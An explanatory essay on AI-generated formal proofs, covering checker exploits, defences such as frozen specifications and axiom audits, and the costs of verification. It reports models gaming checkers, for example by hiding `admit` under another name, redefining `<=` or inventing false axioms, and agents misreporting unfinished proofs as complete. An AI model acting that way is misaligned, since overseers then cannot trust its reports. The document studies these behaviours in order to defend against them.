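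The low cheating rates with the cheat checker may also be underestimates. If the same checker counted the cheating, the figures leave out any exploit it doesn't detect. A model that revises its proof until it passes the cheat checker is in another repair loop, and some of its revisions may be exploits the checker misses.

For Lean, Vero's grader rejected 368 results, about 1.7% of the total from eight runs on each of 2,705 specifications, because the proofs depended on unapproved assumptions. The usual cause was `native_decide`, a legitimate Lean command that settles a question by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check a proof, so most of these cases weren't cheating. The statements could well be true, but the result depends on the compiler being correct.

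It remains unclear how often models exploit the checker in repair loops that use Dafny or bounded model checking. In an early audit of their own Dafny pipeline, Vempaty and colleagues found that about 27% of accepted components had no postcondition tied to the specification, but this can be harmless. For bounded model checking, the nearest figure is the share of invalid harnesses in the AutoSOUP study, which includes unintentional mistakes.

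### Freezing the specification

The most direct defence is to let the model edit only the code and the proof. Vero's grader copies the agent's text from marked regions into a fresh copy of the project before compiling it, so changes outside those regions have no effect. A team could do the same for `expand` by freezing the harness, stubs, contract and CBMC command line, and accepting changes only to the function.

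A specification's meaning can change even if its text doesn't. In Lean, an agent can add a definition that makes `<=` true for any two floating-point numbers and give it priority over the standard one. Every frozen specification that uses `<=` to compare such numbers then becomes easier to satisfy. Vero screens new definitions for this. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a similar precaution for Rocq and Lean, which is to reject additional imports because they can hide redefinitions.

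Freezing the specification also preserves any mistakes in it. In an unfinished operating system, Sonnet 4.5 identified five lemmas whose specifications needed changing, and human experts confirmed all five. One lemma stated that removing the first element of a list always leaves a list without that value, which is false for [1, 1]. A model that has to prove a false statement and can't report the problem can only give up or cheat.

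Vero therefore accepts a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violates it. During development, these proofs exposed 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 libraries. Two of the specifications for decoding Base64, a common text encoding, contradicted each other about the character `=`, and human reviewers had missed the contradiction.

Even with a frozen and correct specification, a model can deliver something the user doesn't want. One Vero task is to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference solution uses an efficient algorithm that is hard to reason about. Three of the four agent configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment. This program is easy to prove correct, and the benchmark's rules allow it. The proof is valid because the specification doesn't limit running time, but with 20 workers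 the program would have to try about 2.4 quintillion assignments.

### Banning assumptions

Searching for forbidden words isn't enough to enforce a ban on assumptions. *TLA-Verus* shows how a model can import `admit`, which accepts the current goal without proof, under the name `shh`, or hide `assume(false)` inside a macro. Its checker recognises both tricks and rejects any proof-skipping marker that wasn't already in the task.

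Lean and Rocq offer a stronger test because they can list every axiom that a finished proof depends on, however the model introduced it. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for proofs about real-time scheduling, runs its audit in a separate process, so nothing the agents did to their own Rocq session can affect the result. Listing axioms doesn't reveal the shortest-path exploit, though, because the exploit introduces none. Vero's developers responded by banning the attribute that attached the algorithm.

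Strict bans, such as one on `native_decide`, also reject good work. Yang and colleagues report that their automatic checks sometimes rejected correct proofs. In bounded model checking, a complete ban on assumptions is impractical because most harnesses need some. BMC-Agent's rule that a new precondition must hold for every observed caller is a workable compromise.

### Hidden tests and separate authors

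Hidden tests help because the model can't tailor its repairs to them. Suppose that in the invented case the tests catch half of the 30 silent errors left after repair. Then 85 functions pass both the check and the tests, and 70 of them are correct, so the share of passing functions that are correct rises from 70% to 82%. If the developer sends the failures back to the model for repair, the tests become part of the loop, and passing them is weaker evidence that the code is correct. Bursuc and colleagues withhold unit tests for this reason, since a model that sees them can easily write code that passes them all.

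They handle attempts to bypass the proof differently. If their filter finds one, they send the filter's error message back to the model for its next try. This probably saves some tasks that would otherwise fail, but it also shows the model which exploits the filter detects. A second filter whose results are never shown to the model would avoid this problem.

The tests must also come from someone who knows what the user wants. If the model wrongly treats a count of 0 as "no output" and also writes the hidden tests, code with that mistake will pass them.

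The same limit applies when a separate model writes the reference specification. *Re:Form* (2025) trains models to write Dafny specifications and rewards a specification that is at least as strong as a reference, meaning it accepts at least as many inputs and restricts the output at least as much. If the reward depended only on Dafny's acceptance, a model could earn it with a postcondition that excludes nothing. But Claude wrote the reference specifications, so if one of them is wrong, the training rewards agreement with the mistake.

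### Human review of the specification

A person who knows what the program is for can correct a misunderstanding that all the models share. If a tool then proves full functional correctness, the reviewer can in principle read the specification and the assumptions and skip the code. For `expand`, the reviewer would read three lines for `decode`, a short contract, and the assumptions about outside code.

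Reviewing the specification works less well for larger systems. Tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench average 498 lines of specification, compared with 54 lines of proof in the human versions. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest and the defects in Vero show. They should therefore also run the specification on example outputs, including wrong ones, to check that it rejects them.

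When a check is partial, someone has to review what the code does as well as the specification, because the checked property does not constrain most of the program's behaviour.

Yuan and colleagues' system makes that easier. It translates the code into plain language by mostly fixed rules, highlights lines that may not match the request, and asks the user about them. The share of programs that passed their tests at the first attempt rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the setting. Users can't find every bug this way, since 17% to 18% of the bugs in the group's earlier study weren't visible in such descriptions, mostly because they involved details of Python or its libraries.

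Specification review is most useful before the repair loop starts. If the model can still change the specification during repair, the reviewer gets a version that the code already satisfies and has to notice what is missing from it. A reviewer who approves and freezes the specification first only has to read the changes requested later, each of which comes with a reason to check.

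## When a partial check is worth its cost

Reviewing specifications, writing harnesses, sorting out false alarms and repairing proofs after changes all take people's time. A team can't do all of this for all of its code, so it has to decide which checks to run on which parts.

### Where the money goes

Computation is usually the cheapest part of a bounded check. Most of the solver runs described so far took between a few seconds and half an hour, and an hour of computer time costs far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

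Harnesses take more time. In the study of 89 known defects, people took a median of 72 minutes to write one. *HarnessLLM* uses a language model to turn existing tests into Kani harnesses, in an average of 145 seconds each. Its 294 harnesses for nine Rust libraries exposed six memory-safety bugs, or about two hours of generation per bug. The method needs code that already has tests, and the 145 seconds don't include time to check which inputs a harness leaves out.

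False alarms can be an even greater burden. Daniel Kroening, one of CBMC's creators, told Junges that frequent false alarms destroy a team's confidence in a tool, and that CBMC can eliminate them. That holds only if the harness and stubs exclude everything that can't happen in the real program. In the BMC-Agent experiment, which Kroening co-authored, CBMC produced 3,670 counterexamples on VibeOS, and the researchers confirmed 21 bugs.

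By Sun and colleagues' estimate, the model in that experiment cost about $4.30 per confirmed bug. This omits 14.1 hours of running time, the work of fixing the bugs, and the time people spent reading BMC-Agent's 43 reported candidates. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour per candidate (both numbers are invented). The reading then costs $2,150, or about $102 per bug, 24 times the model cost. FM-Agent reported 120 candidates for 20 bugs, so reading its reports would cost $300 per bug. At these prices, the share of reports that are real affects the cost per bug much more than the price of the model does.

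A full proof also needs a specification, and writing one is still mostly human work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company turned a cryptography paper into a Lean proof. People worked on the proof for one to two times as long as they took to write the paper, whereas ten times as long is common. Most of that time went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed in dozens of rounds.

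### A rule for choosing

A check is worth buying if the expected loss it removes is larger than its cost. For each kind of error, the expected loss is the chance that the error does damage, multiplied by the size of the damage. A check removes the share of that loss that comes from errors it catches:

```
value of a check = sum, over the kinds of error, of
                   chance × damage × share caught

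buy the partial check if  value(partial) > cost(partial)
then add the proof if     value(full) - value(partial) > cost(full)
```

The chance is what remains after the team's usual tests and reviews. In the last line, the proof's value comes only from catching errors that the partial check would miss. If the partial check isn't worth doing, the team compares the proof's full value with its cost.

### Two cases with invented numbers

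All the figures in these two cases are invented. The partial check costs $1,000 and catches 75% of runtime errors but no functional errors. The full proof removes all runtime errors and 85% of functional errors.

The 75% is close to the 74% of known defects that the original harnesses found in the 2025 study. The proof misses 15% of functional errors because specifications can be wrong or incomplete. In the VCG experiments, 11% to 15% of fully verified programs failed hidden tests. That is a different measure, but it suggests that some allowance for missed errors is reasonable.

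| | Packet parser | Payment routine |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime error | 5% chance of losing $1,000,000 | 1% chance of losing $20,000 |
| Functional error | 10% chance of losing $20,000 | 10% chance of losing $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss with neither check | $52,000 | $100,200 |
| Removed by the partial check | $37,500 | $150 |
| Removed by the full proof | $51,700 | $85,200 |

For the parser, the partial check costs $1,000 and removes $37,500 of expected loss. A full proof removes $51,700, which is $14,200 more. At $40,000, the proof would cost less than the total loss it removes but more than the loss it removes beyond the partial check. The team should stop at the partial check if the proof costs more than $14,200.

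Most of that extra value, $12,500, comes from memory errors that the partial check missed, so a better harness reduces the value of adding the proof. If the proof costs $10,000, it is worth adding when the partial check catches 75% of runtime errors. If an improved harness catches 95%, the proof adds only $4,200 and is no longer worth its price. The break-even detection rate is about 83%.

For the payment routine, the partial check removes $150 of expected loss and costs $1,000, so the team shouldn't buy it. The full proof removes $85,200 and costs $10,000, so it is worth buying. This choice depends on how likely a wrong result is, and the proof breaks even when that chance is about 1.2%. If thorough testing had already reduced the chance from 10% to 1%, the proof would remove $8,700 and the team should buy neither check.

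The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the parser belongs to an open-source library, the users suffer the $1,000,000 loss and the maintainers pay for the check. Maintainers who count only their own losses may find even $1,000 too much. Companies that depend on such a library therefore have a reason to pay for its checks.

### Proof costs before and after language models

A full proof used to be too expensive for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a blog post, puts the proof of the seL4 kernel at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, and that of the CompCert compiler at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. Assuming, for illustration, $200,000 per person-year, seL4's proof would cost $4 million, and few programs have an expected loss that large.

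The post's author works on CertiRocq, another verified compiler, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one of its translation steps correct. The model produced about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. The author wrote no proof code but pointed the model to the next task and explained the reasoning when it got stuck. The model could copy the technique of the earlier proof, so a proof that needed a new idea might have taken longer.

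A proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, took 27 working days with AI, according to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean. The estimate without AI was five to six months, four or five times as long.

Cryptography has the most detailed reports. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. Early in the project, one layer of the encryption standard ML-KEM took about six months to verify. Specifying, writing and verifying an additional algorithm now takes about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review. The whole development has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, about 14 to one. Suppose the review takes three eight-hour days at the invented $100 an hour, or $2,400.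 Proving a parser of similar difficulty would then stay below the invented case's $14,200 limit as long as the agent's week costs less than $11,800. A parser without a published standard would probably cost more, because someone would have to work out the specification first.

These comparisons all point the same way, but none is a controlled experiment. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain because their tools and agents changed so much during the project. The other researchers compare a proof they made with AI to an estimate or an earlier proof they had learned from.

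Some of the largest savings in human time are for proofs of weaker properties. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that agents implemented the encryption scheme FrodoKEM in SPARK with about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version. That is a 40-fold reduction, or about 20-fold if the count includes reviewing and preparing the agents' instructions. The paper calls the comparison illustrative. Both versions are proved free of runtime errors, but neither is proved to compute the right function.

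Porting an existing proof also takes less work than inventing one. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel agents moved the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. They started from 149,038 lines of Rocq that already contained every definition and theorem. The Lean version has 391,963 lines, and the complete system took the agents 12,435 sessions to write.

### The Signal verification for under $500

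CryptoProver, the system presented in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Chuyue Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026), verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic that Signal uses. The proof didn't cover the Signal protocol, which determines how two phones agree on keys and encrypt messages. Inc. Russia confused the two when it claimed that a tool verified the protocol for less than $500.

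The CryptoProver run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model charges. People supplied the contracts of the library's public functions, a trusted collection of definitions and arithmetic facts with 48 axioms, and the order in which to prove the modules. CryptoProver wrote the internal specifications and the proofs. The library's developers had reported a five-month effort by three people. Chuyue Sun and colleagues say the two times aren't directly comparable, because the 11.4 hours don't include the time people spent preparing these inputs, and the five months are calendar time.

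Less successful attempts show what else the price leaves out:

| Attempt | Model charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of CryptoProver | $1,452 | reported 97.1% of the proof obligations as done; an audit found 11 proofs that rested on invented axioms and 5 that broke other modules |
| Claude Fable 5 without CryptoProver's tools and safeguards | $1,117.17 | reported that it had finished, with 7 errors left |
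| CryptoProver with Claude Fable 5 | $466.99 | complete |
| CryptoProver with Claude Opus 4.8 | $856.55 | complete, after 62.3 hours |

Ten of the 11 invented axioms were false for some inputs. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45, so it had been capable of the work. The early version only had instructions against adding axioms, while the final one rejects any new axiom automatically.

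The four attempts together cost nearly $3,900, so $467 is the price of repeating the job once a working method exists. Both amounts are small next to the cost of fifteen person-months of expert work, even if the prepared inputs account for much of that time. A team with a new library should still budget for failed attempts and an audit.

The price can drop much further when the specification is finished and the program is small. CryptoProver proved an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher in 15 minutes for $4.14, after people had written and tested a formal version of the standard. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors.

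A separate project verified much more of Signal. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Google DeepMind took four weeks to prove that Signal's core cryptographic code has certain security properties, and human experts reviewed every specification. The proof is for a compiled ARM program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, and contains about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines, more than many teams would have time to read.

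UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* says that DeepMind did the work for free and didn't disclose the cost. Earlier verification work at Signal also made the project faster. So nobody has published a price for verifying the Signal protocol, and $500 is certainly too low.

### Keeping a proof valid

A proof can stop working even when the code stays the same. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes SPARK code for copying memory that Ochem had proved seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the newer prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer prove it. Ochem estimated that the repair would take several days and had put it off for years. An agent did it in about an hour after a few hints. This was one small project, and Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the prover, but anyone can rerun the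 published result.

Proofs also need repair when the code changes. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has to be cautious about updating a cryptographic library it has verified because the audits take so long. For SymCrypt, agents now do much of the repair work after changes to the code or the tools. *ShannonProver* (2026) reports the cost of similar work. Its agents wrote a complete proof about the encryption scheme ChaCha20-Poly1305 for about $420, and rerunning them after an expert restructures the proof costs a few hundred dollars and takes at most a day.

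The cost of a proof includes repairing it when the code changes. Suppose the proof of the parser costs $10,000 and each later change to the code requires a $300 repair (again invented figures). The proof adds $14,200 of value, so fourteen repairs use up the remaining $4,200. If the parser changes every week, that takes about three months. For the payment routine, it would take about 250 repairs to use up the proof's remaining value.

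Chuyue Sun and colleagues call the maintainability of generated proofs a pressing open question. It matters less if regenerating a proof is cheap, because a team can then replace the old one without anyone having to understand it. Contracts can't be replaced this way, because people have to read and update them themselves. Relying on regeneration also makes the team dependent on whoever sells the model. The CertiRocq developer finds that dependence disconcerting, since prices and availability can change at any time.

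### Code that suits each check

A partial check is more worthwhile when loops have a small natural limit, because a bounded result can then cover every permitted run, leaving fewer runtime errors for a full proof to rule out. Ho and colleagues describe how Amazon's implementation of ML-KEM combines the two methods. Proofs in the HOL Light proof assistant establish that the core assembly routines compute the right results, and CBMC checks the surrounding C code for memory errors and integer overflow. Bounded methods are less suitable when inputs can be any length. Apple's proofs for the signature standard ML-DSA use a tool that can't handle messages of arbitrary length, so the company tests those cases thoroughly instead.

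Hostile input makes memory errors more likely and more expensive, so the partial check is well worth its cost. It can also justify a proof that no runtime errors occur, which SPARK users call the Silver level. For the parser, removing the remaining memory errors is worth $12,500, while removing functional errors is worth only $1,700. If a Silver proof costs much less than a functional one, as it usually does, the team should do only the Silver proof.

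A partial check is also better suited to code that changes often. The harness for `expand` still works after someone rewrites the loops, unless the function's arguments or the required bounds change. Amazon can therefore rerun its unit proofs on every change. A deductive proof contains invariants about the specific loops in the code, and rewriting the loops invalidates them.

A full proof is more worthwhile when the specification is short and stable. Cryptographic standards are the best example, since they rarely change and come with official test values. Payment rules, by contrast, may change every few months and have many exceptions, so a complete specification could be as hard to get right as the code.

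The payment team doesn't need a complete specification, though. A $10,000 proof pays for itself if it removes about a tenth of the wrong results. Proving a few rules might be enough, for example that no payment goes through twice and that debits equal credits. Such rules tend to stay the same when prices, discounts and taxes change.

Running a partial check first often makes sense even if a team plans to complete a full proof. Sun and colleagues point out that when a deductive proof attempt fails, the tool typically gives no concrete counterexample. The developer then has to find out whether the code is wrong, the invariant is too weak or the prover needs more help. A bounded check can find many of the bugs beforehand, with an input that triggers each one.

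### Whether partial checks breed false confidence

One objection to this way of choosing is that it ignores how people react when a check passes. A developer who sees "verified" may skip a review or a test, so the program could end up with more bugs than it would have had without the check. Proofcraft's founders have the same worry about full proofs with AI-written specifications.

There is little direct evidence on how developers read such labels. In Viverra's experiment, crowdworkers used "FACT" comments to answer questions about code, but nobody tested whether they understood the bound. Symbolic Software (2026) writes that it reported six vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a firm that specialises in formal verification, and that the firm's public response left out four of them. This is suggestive at most, because it is one party's account of a dispute and doesn't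 show that any user had relied on a label.

The best-documented misreadings are by language models. In the early CryptoProver campaign, the agent treated success on one module as evidence that the work was done, although some of those proofs had broken other modules. Similarly, Claude Fable 5, working without CryptoProver's safeguards, declared the whole library finished while the full check was still running. The last checks it had completed covered only single modules. People may be more careful, but software development now routinely involves coding agents that read "verified" and move on to the next task.

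Suppose that in the two invented cases the label leads the team to drop a review that had been catching 30% of all errors, independently of the partial check. For the payment routine, the expected loss rises from $100,200 to about $142,900, because the review had been catching wrong results and the check catches none. For the parser, the expected loss still falls, from $52,000 to about $20,700. Dropping the review would cancel the benefit of the parser's check only if the review had been catching about 72% of all errors.

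The objection is therefore strongest where the partial check already wasn't worth its cost. A team that checks its payment routine only for crashes gains almost nothing and may stop looking for the errors that matter. For the parser, skipping the check would prevent a smaller loss but leave most of a $50,000 expected loss in place. It would be better to run the check and keep the review, focusing it on what the check doesn't cover, such as wrong output and inputs outside the harness.
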